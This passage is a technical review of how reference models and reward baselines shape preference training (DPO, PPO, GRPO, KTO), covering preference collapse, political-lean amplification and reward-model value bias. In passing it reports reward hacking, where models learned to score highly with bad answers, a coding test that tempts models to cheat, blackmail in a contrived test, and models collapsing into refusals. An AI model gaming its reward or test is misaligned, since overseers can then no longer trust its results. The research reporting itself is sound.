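| Share before training | $\beta = 2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% | 98% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% | over 99% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% | over 99% |

Only the ratio of reward to $\beta$ matters, so halving $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling the reward. An answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

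Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out that this bias remains even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model reproduces the annotators' split only if the reference model was evenly split. They call the extreme case, in which a minority view disappears almost completely, "preference collapse".

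They also looked for the conditions that produce it. When they sampled two answers to a prompt, the reference model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preference was more evenly split. But this test compares exact wordings. A text's probability shrinks with every word, so the longer of two answers can look far less likely even if both give the same advice. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a model drops a minority view.

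It is also debatable whether a model should reproduce the annotators' split. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but shouldn't repeat in half its answers. Matching the split makes more sense for a question about family duty, where neither answer is a mistake.

### The same ratio in DPO

In DPO, the reference model appears directly in the quantity that training minimizes for each pair:

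$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

Each term acts as an implied score for one answer, based on how much more likely the answer has become since training began. Every answer starts at zero, however often the default model gives it.

If a share $p$ of annotators chooses family duty over the alternative, this loss is lowest when the model's odds of giving a family-duty answer are $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$ times their starting value. SFT on the same answers in the same proportions trains the model to give the family-duty answer with probability $p$, whatever its starting odds. The next table compares the two methods at the common setting $\beta = 0.1$.

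| Labels favoring family duty | SFT | DPO from a 2% start | DPO from an even start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 13% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 54% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | over 99% |

When annotators are evenly split, DPO leaves the model unchanged, even if its default strongly favors one answer. But a fairly small majority can make the model favor their answer much more strongly than the annotators do as a group. These results assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training runs often stop well before that, so experiments are needed.

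### How much standard preference data change a model's stances

*Value Drifts* shows when a model's stances change during training. Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They fine-tuned each on WildChat or Alpaca, then did preference training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. At regular intervals, GPT-4o scored the stances in the models' answers to the study's 550 value questions.

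Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly moved the models toward their training data. Training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised the probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

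Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference data then cause "minimal to no" change, but the results in their table are more mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, support for climate action rose by 0.27 with one method and by 0.20 with another. Both shifts are larger than Alpaca's effect on stances toward immigration, although the topics differ. The evidence supports the weaker claim that preference data usually change a model's stances less than SFT on WildChat does.

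The training settings also favored SFT. It used about 256,000 examples from WildChat, while preference training used 61,000 preference pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also 2 to 40 times higher in SFT. These settings are typical, so the result is informative about ordinary practice, but it doesn't show how much preference training could do under equal conditions.

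### Training on openly opposed answers

Most UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF pairs have too small a value gap to test whether preference training can change a stance. Bhatia and colleagues therefore also trained models on their 9,453 pairs of answers for and against a given value. They always labeled the supporting answer "chosen" in some runs and the opposing answer "chosen" in others.

The study compared three methods that differ in how they use a reference model. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a separate reward model and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) builds the reference model into its loss. SimPO, a variant of DPO, has no reference model. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and the training signal weakens once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

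The table gives the average change in the probability of the stance the pairs favored, calculated from the published results for 11 topics.

| Starting model | Stance favored | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Support | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3B after WildChat | Opposition | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 4B after WildChat | Opposition | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
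| Llama 3B after Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3B after Alpaca | Opposition | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

In the Alpaca rows, the appendix lists identical shifts for Qwen and Llama, so one set is presumably a copying error.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the SFT model already has but moves it only partway towards a stance it rarely takes. The Qwen results after WildChat fit this conclusion, but the Llama results don't, because Llama moved slightly further towards opposition than towards support. On abortion, Llama's probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so it must have started at 0.10 or less and ended at 0.90 or more.

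The main example of partial movement also contains a labeling mistake. When the pairs favored opposition to immigration, the text reports 0.46 as the change in support, but according to the appendix, opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06. The rise in opposition is close to the 0.53 rise in support when the pairs favored support, so this example is weak evidence that the starting stance held the model back.

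They attribute the small changes under PPO to the penalty. But PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model a long way towards opposition, and further than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. The listed penalty coefficient is only 0.05, so a one-point reward advantage would eventually multiply an answer's odds by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The penalty alone can therefore hardly explain why the WildChat models barely moved. PPO also learns only from answers the model produces during training, and a model that has learned from WildChat to give neutral answers or refuse may seldom produce an opposing answer for the reward model to score.

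The comparison between methods doesn't isolate the effect of the reference model either. SimPO has no reference model, yet it changed stances less than DPO in every row. DPO's learning rate was 20 times higher than those of SimPO and PPO, which could account for much of the difference. Running all three at several learning rates would help separate these effects.

Bhatia and colleagues also reverse the usual description of DPO's $\beta$, writing that smaller values keep the model closer to the reference model and larger values allow more change. In the formula above, a smaller $\beta$ allows more change, which matches their own description of PPO. Lowering $\beta$ does shrink each DPO update, so a short run could behave as they describe, but common optimizers rescale updates and would largely cancel this effect. They report that an experiment confirmed their description. Either they reversed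 the wording by mistake or their runs behaved unusually, so their report isn't a good reason to lower $\beta$ in the hope of preserving a model's stances.

### When balanced data leave an unbalanced model

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (October 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues varied the model's starting stance and the training data separately. They used multiple-choice survey questions on which two groups of Americans gave different majority answers. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

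For each pair of groups, they built 11 training sets in which the first group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. The training sets contained reworded versions of half the survey questions. The researchers tested each model on the original wording of those questions and on the other half.

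The researchers count how often a model's answers match each group's, ignoring answers that match neither. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model's answers match the Democrats' on 85% of the questions, it has amplified the imbalance by 15 points. The table gives the average amplification on covered questions, calculated from the published results for all models and groups. The last column comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers tried to remove a political lean from Llama.

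| Training path | Average amplification, in points | Leaning Llama models that no data mixture could balance, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | 0 (with a second round of SFT) |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | 2 at most |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | 2 at most |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | 4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | 3 |

Liu and colleagues report amplification on covered questions in every case, but their table includes one exception among 45 combinations. On uncovered questions, the models leaned the same way as the data but usually less strongly.

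Part of the amplification comes from recording only the model's most likely answer. If a model learned a 70/30 split perfectly and applied it to every question, the Democratic answer would always be the most likely, and the model would be recorded as 100% Democratic. By this measure, a model that learned every mixture perfectly would show an average amplification of 25 points. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found some amplification, although it shrank most for SFT.

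That second measure has a similar weakness, because it scores how much closer a model is to one group's distribution of answers than to the other's. If the groups split 55/45 and 45/55, a model at 70/30 already gets the maximum score. The amplification from SFT may therefore be much smaller in the answers users would see. The evidence for amplification is more convincing for DPO, which made the models far more certain of their top answers, as the formula predicts for a small $\beta$.

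The second experiment is more directly relevant to the reference model. The researchers used SFT to create 11 versions of Llama, whose answers sided with Democrats between 0% and 99% of the time. They then trained each version further on every mixture of the two parties' answers.

A second round of SFT brought all 11 versions to an even balance when 40% to 60% of the answers in the new data were Democratic. DPO on balanced data left each version close to where it had started, and reversing a strong lean took a clear majority of answers from the other side. This matches the calculation above, in which an answer given 2% of the time stays at 2% if the labels are evenly split and reaches 50% only if about 60% of them favor it.

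With DPO, collecting equal numbers of votes for each political side preserves whatever lean the default answer already has. A developer who wants a politically balanced model could easily make this mistake, because equal numbers seem fair.

The penalty is only one reason that a starting lean persists. Liu and colleagues ran GRPO without a penalty, and it still preserved earlier preferences. Because GRPO scores answers against one another, a model learns nothing from a prompt if all eight of its sampled answers choose the same option. An option with a 2% probability appears among eight samples only 15% of the time. The starting model would therefore still influence training if the reference model were removed from the formula.

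SFT again had a higher learning rate, 40 times that of DPO and GRPO. Larger steps could explain some of its success in restoring balance, but not why DPO should stay where it started when trained on balanced data, even after unlimited training.

A model can also retain traces of an earlier political lean after training gives it a new one. The researchers scaled down the changes that the final training stage had made to the models' settings. In models trained in two stages, first on Republican answers and then on Democratic ones, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back. In models that had been Democratic throughout, only 1% flipped. Two models can therefore give the same default answers but behave very differently after a small further change.

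### Reward models have starting points too

The discussion so far takes the reward as given and covers only how the reference model brings the default's values into training. But developers also build reward models from existing language models, which have their own leanings.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as the answer. They then compared how the models ranked words from a list psychologists use to separate two broad kinds of value. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, while "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

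Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. In 27 negative versions, which asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were moderate, from 0.40 to 0.43.

The preference is relative, since even Llama-based models placed more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words. They averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

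In the clearest example, one developer trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". The annotators' choices were the same for both models, so they can't explain the difference.

Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the original Llama and Gemma language models, which already differed in the same way in how likely they were to produce these words before any instruction training. They also applied the ratio from DPO to the two families, treating Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained with a reward. The implied reward was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love" in all 21 pairings of models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

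The researchers then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical settings. With 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two narrowed early, stabilized about a third of the way through training and never closed. With another dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. When they added reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma's, 100,000 pairs weren't enough to close the gap with either of the other two.

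A large gap also remained in two publicly available reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had added a term to the training objective that preserves the original model's ability to write text. This term might also preserve the original model's values, so the effect of the amount of data alone can't be determined from these two models.

This evidence comes from very short answers, and a reward model that scores the word "Freedom" highly won't necessarily score advice about personal boundaries above advice about family duty. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, still far shorter than a chatbot's reply. It is plausible that these patterns extend to whole answers, but this is untested.

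If it holds, a developer who builds both the chatbot and the reward model from Llama counts Llama's leanings twice. Those leanings raise both the reward for certain answers and the starting probability of those answers, which training then scales according to the reward. Comparing reward models from several families would at least show where their scores depend on the base model instead of the annotators.

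### What the reference model protects

The case for keeping the penalty is strong. A reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it learned from, so a chatbot whose answers differ too much from those can get high scores for answers with no merit. Rafailov and colleagues also say the penalty keeps answers varied, since without it the best strategy is to give the single highest-scoring answer every time. When some of the GRPO models in Meta's five-country study collapsed into refusals, the researchers strengthened this penalty.

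Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a string of nonsense ten points more than any sensible answer. Without a penalty for departing from the reference model, the ideal chatbot would produce only that string. With the penalty at $\beta = 1$, and a reference model that gives the nonsense a probability of one in ten million, the reward multiplies the string's odds by about 22,000, but it still appears only 0.2% of the time.

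The same mechanism holds back the family-duty answer. The formula uses only an answer's starting probability, so it treats an answer that is rare because it is nonsense the same as one that is rare because of the default's values.

To separate the two, Xiao and colleagues first replaced the penalty with a term that rewards variety and doesn't depend on the reference model. In theory, this makes the chatbot match the annotators' split exactly. In practice, the small model OPT-1.3B began to write unnatural text. Its perplexity, which is generally lower for more fluent text, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty. A larger model, Llama-2-7B, was affected much less, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 under the standard penalty.

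The second version uses the reference model mainly to filter for plausible text. It scores answers above a set probability under the reference model on reward and variety alone, and applies the usual penalty only to answers below that threshold. This reduced the mismatch between the chatbot's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT.

This division is sensible, but the filter depends on the same probabilities. A family-duty answer that the default almost never gives could fall below the threshold and receive the usual penalty again. The results also measure agreement with a reward model, which may have inherited biases.

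### Changing the starting point

Another option is to keep the penalty and change the reference model. In the first example, using SFT to raise the share of family-duty answers from 2% to 20% would raise the final share from 13% to 65%, with the same reward and $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues do something similar when the SFT model behind a dataset isn't available. They fine-tune a model on the chosen answers and use it as the reference, which moves the reference point towards what annotators preferred.

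Evidence from a much larger system also suggests that SFT is the stage to change. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) applied Gemini's usual SFT to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the released models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two versions of each model behaved very similarly on moral dilemmas, unsafe requests, harmless requests that look dangerous, and a programming task that tempts a model to cheat.

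The researchers hadn't expected this result, and they warn against assuming that it applies to other model families or future versions of Gemini. The result agrees with the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that SFT sets much of a model's behavior, but it doesn't show that a penalty limited how much the later stages changed the model. Those stages may have rewarded other things, such as correct code, and created little pressure to change how the model handles a dilemma.

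Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing SFT examples that show an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied include negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest one possible reason. They took Llama models with opposite leanings, had each answer 5,000 questions from standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge or common sense, and fine-tuned smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up their teacher's leanings on the survey questions, although the training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer could therefore remove every political answer from an SFT dataset and still pass on the lean of the model that wrote the rest.

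## Setting the zero of the reward at a default answer

The reference model affects training through a penalty, but a default answer can also affect the reward itself. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so developers have to choose which answer scores zero. They can give the default answer a zero by subtracting its score from the score of every answer.

Early researchers chose where to set the zero mainly for convenience. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people compared short clips of gameplay, and the researchers shifted the resulting rewards to average zero. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts and set the zero at the average score of summaries the posters had written. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with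 human feedback* (2022) did much the same with human-written answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

Subtracting the default's score from the score of every answer doesn't change which model is best, even if the amount subtracted differs from prompt to prompt. In the solution to the penalized objective, subtracting $b(x)$ from the score of every answer to prompt $x$ multiplies each answer's weight by $e^{-b(x)/\beta}$. This factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In the earlier example, training would raise the share of family-duty answers from 2% to 13% whether the default scored 1, 0 or −40. A developer can therefore safely subtract the default's score even if the default is biased.

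Shifting the zero is still useful in practice. If every answer scores around 50, training strongly pushes up the probability of each sampled answer, and the useful signal is the small difference between these large pushes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting the average score of the model's own answers to make training more stable.

### When the zero starts to matter

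Shifting the reward scores can change the result of training if part of the reward stays fixed. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a rule that gives a reward of −1 to any summary without an end marker. This is a penalty if finished summaries average zero. If a developer shifted the finished summaries' scores to average −5 but kept the −1 unchanged, a model could get a higher reward by always omitting the end marker.

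The effect of shifting the zero also depends on how many rewards each answer gets. Stiennon and colleagues gave one reward per summary. If a model gets a reward for each segment of its answer, adding one point to each reward gives a ten-segment answer ten extra points and a three-segment answer three. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) found that subtracting one overall average from every segment's reward failed to train a good model, because early segments ended up with strongly negative rewards.

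Developers also sometimes combine several reward models by taking the lowest score, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the lowest score is meaningless if each reward model has its own zero. To fix this, the researchers train each model so that its scores for the two answers in a pair add up to roughly zero.

Setting the default's score to zero would also give the reward models a common zero, but it can produce a different winner. Suppose reward model A scores the family-duty answer two points above the default, and reward model B scores it one point below.

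| Where the zero is | Family duty (A, B) | Default (A, B) | Lowest scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 12, 1 | 10, 2 | 1 against 2 | Default |
| Average of the pair | 1, −0.5 | −1, 0.5 | −0.5 against −1 | Family duty |
| Default answer | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | −1 against 0 | Default |

With its score at zero, the default loses only to an answer that every reward model prefers.

### Rewarding answers for beating a reference

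The zero also matters when developers bend the reward scale. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer "good" if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. They use its logarithm as the reward:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

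The slope of this curve shows how much a small improvement in an answer raises its reward. It is 0.95 at three points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference, and 0.05 at three points above. Training therefore rewards improvement most in answers worse than the reference and little in those that already beat it easily.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, while the transformed reward multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller increase is sensible because a reward model probably can't reliably tell the two answers apart.

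A stronger reference moves the steep part of the curve up. The table again uses the family-duty answer, which starts at 2% and scores two points above the default, with the same $\beta = 1$.

| Reward | Family-duty share after training |
|---|---|
| Raw | 13.1% |
| Transformed, reference three points below the default | 2.1% |
| Transformed, reference is the default | 3.5% |
| Transformed, reference three points above the default | 10.4% |

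With the default as the reference, training can at most double another answer's odds relative to the default, however much annotators like that answer. Halving $\beta$ raises the limit to a factor of four. Wang and colleagues used a weaker penalty with the transformed reward so that training with and without the transformation moved the model equally far from its starting point.

They also avoided using a typical default as the reference. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the SFT model's scores on each prompt, estimated from 64 sampled answers, so it was better than most defaults. For harmlessness, it was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that".

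In tests on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced the model's habits of writing lists and telling users to consult a professional, which the raw reward had encouraged. The judges were all models, and one counted a helpful answer as a win only if it beat the 85th percentile, the same threshold used in training. Wang and colleagues report that other thresholds gave consistent results.

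They also tested the two steps separately. Subtracting the reference score without applying a nonlinear transformation made no difference, as expected from the algebra. Applying the transformation around the same zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward, because that zero could be far too high for some prompts and far too low for others.

The choice of reference also affects how a model balances several goals. Suppose one answer beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references each 90% of the time, and another beats them 45% and 99% of the time, respectively. Their raw scores have the same sum, but summing the transformed scores makes the balanced answer 1.8 times as likely. Lowering the reference for one goal makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

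### A reward with a ceiling and a floor

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the chance of beating the reference as the reward, without taking the logarithm. Their reference answers come from the SFT model, so they are ordinary default answers. Their standard setup averages the reward over ten reference answers, though one was enough for good results.

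The slope of this curve is 0.25 at the reference and falls to about 0.05 three points away on either side. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it gives little extra reward for a small improvement to a very poor answer. Fu and colleagues argue that it suits training because the model's early answers are close to the reference, where the curve is steepest.

They trained Gemma2-2B on UltraFeedback with PPO and compared several ways of reshaping the reward. The table shows length-controlled win rates against the SFT model on AlpacaEval's prompts, and scores on MT-Bench, where a judge rates each answer on its own.

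| Reward | Win rate against the SFT model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid, default answers as reference | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The model trained on raw rewards had learned to get high scores for bad answers. The sigmoid did best, but simple rescaling came close without any reference answer, so most of the benefit probably came from limiting the size of the reward. The win rate is also slightly biased toward the sigmoid, because the sigmoid reward estimates the chance of beating the SFT model's answers, and the win rate was measured against that model.

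The poor result for the log-sigmoid doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who tried a range of penalties. Fu and colleagues list only one penalty for these runs, and it is weak.

The position of the reference still mattered, since sigmoid-like curves centered on the default did better than uncentered ones. When Fu and colleagues moved the steep part three points above the default, the model learned slowly at first and later exploited flaws in the reward. They acknowledge that their method only slightly improves the best version of a model. It mainly keeps the model good for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training.

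### KTO and prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that learns from single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, such as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Their prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, and that losses weigh more. A common version of the formula is

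$$v(z) = \begin{cases} (z-z_0)^{0.88} & \text{if } z \ge z_0 \\ -2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88} & \text{if } z < z_0 \end{cases}$$

where $z$ is the outcome and $z_0$ is the reference point. For a typical person, gaining $100 is worth about 58 units and losing $100 costs about 129. The reference point belongs to the person and may be their current wealth, the example in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024), or what they expected to get. Someone who expected a $200 bonus may experience $100 as a loss.

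In KTO, the outcome is DPO's implied score without the factor $\beta$, or $r = \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Training tries to increase

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{for a desirable answer} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{for an undesirable answer} \end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is meant to be the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the reference model. Measuring this properly would require sampling many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from each small batch of examples. They pair every prompt with the answer to a different prompt, average the implied scores of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero.

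For example, a batch might pair the question about the sister with an answer about tax. If three mismatched pairs score 0.3, −0.6 and 0.9, the reference point for the whole batch is their average, 0.2. The researchers don't use the correctly matched answers because people often chose those for being especially good or bad, which would make the average unrepresentative.

This reference point depends on the model, not the user. It starts at zero whether the default answer is excellent or terrible, and it is the same for two users who expect opposite advice about lending money. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have said, but they don't test this.

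KTO's weights also differ from those in prospect theory. Prospect theory gives an outcome the heavier weight if it falls below the reference point, whereas KTO weights an answer by its label, even if a desirable answer is currently below the reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend giving desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, the reverse of loss aversion. With one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones, $\lambda_D$ would be 10 to 15 times $\lambda_U$. But for tasks such as preventing toxic language, they suggest weighting undesirable answers more heavily.

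Removing the reference point from KTO lowered accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K from 53.5% to 49.5%, and on the reasoning benchmark BBH from 52.6% to 49.0%. DPO scored 40.0% and 44.1%, so most of KTO's advantage over DPO in this test came from something other than the reference point.

Many of the experiments also used preference pairs, relabeling the chosen answer "desirable" and the rejected one "undesirable". Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. If the default is always on the rejected side, as in character training, KTO would treat every default as undesirable, even those that annotators would have found acceptable.

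### Letting annotators reject every answer

To find out whether an answer is acceptable, researchers have to ask. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a "reject all" option to each comparison and fix its score at zero. The chance of choosing answer $i$ is then

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{1 + \sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

and an answer with a positive score is one that annotators would choose over rejecting everything. The table shows what happens when both answers' scores drop by three points.

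| Family-duty score | Default score | Choose family duty | Choose default | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| −2 | −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% |

Among annotators who choose an answer, 73% choose family duty in both rows, so an ordinary comparison couldn't distinguish them.

Rho and Lee tested this with a small model that wrote film reviews. When it wrote 32 reviews per prompt and a reward model picked the best, the reward model wrongly approved an unacceptable review on 210 of 1,000 prompts, up from 104 with a single review. Checking each batch of 16 against a stricter threshold cut this to 63 and slightly lowered average quality. Rho and Lee used a sentiment classifier with added noise and a built-in zero in place of human annotators, so the test shows that a reward model can learn a fixed standard but doesn't show that people have one.

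The extra option means more labels are needed, because a rejection gives no information about which answer is better. In the second row of the table, collecting 1,000 choices would take about 6,400 labels. Rho and Lee acknowledge that the formula also has the problem with near-duplicate answers described earlier.

Some projects already collect such votes but make little use of them. Rho and Lee report that the developers of the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset removed pairs that annotators had marked "Neither response is valid". *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents, records "both unacceptable" separately but counts it as a tie in its ratings. This is reasonable for a ranking, but the ratings can't show that both agents failed.

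Another option is to ask a yes-or-no question about each answer. *RLBFF* (2025) trains a reward model to reply "Yes" or "No" and uses $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$ as the reward, so the reward is zero when the two replies are equally likely. If the training data contains more of one label than the other, this changes which answers get a reward of zero.

An absolute zero is most useful for deciding whether to answer at all. *ZeroPoint* (2026), a model that chooses among listed options, uses a fixed zero to make this decision. The zero did not change which option the model ranked first. In the released version, most of the improvement at declining to choose came from training on examples where no option was right.

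### When people's standards change

Even a zero based on people's verdicts can shift over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with enough votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If ties are ignored, Rho and Lee's formula would convert that rise into a drop of about half a point in every answer's score.

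The rankings hardly changed, and throughout 2024 voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often as before. Chen and colleagues also found the increase in "both are bad" votes when they followed the same voters over time, and it remained after they controlled for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts. They suggest that people had become used to better models. That would fit prospect theory, in which the reference point is personal and can change, better than it would fit KTO. But the data don't show which other models each voter had used, and voters may instead have looked more closely for mistakes.

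Unchanged models can help correct for this. To adjust a model's results, Chen and colleagues estimated each month's change in harshness from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it. This cut the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19. A fixed set of default answers could serve the same purpose, even if the answers aren't neutral or good, as long as people keep judging them alongside newer ones.

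Keeping old models in the comparison uses up votes that could go to new ones. Removing the drift can also be a mistake, because a company may want to know whether its answers meet users' current standards. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both versions. They also suggest that every comparison ask for a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability. This would preserve the ranking information that rejections lose, but annotators would have more questions to answer.
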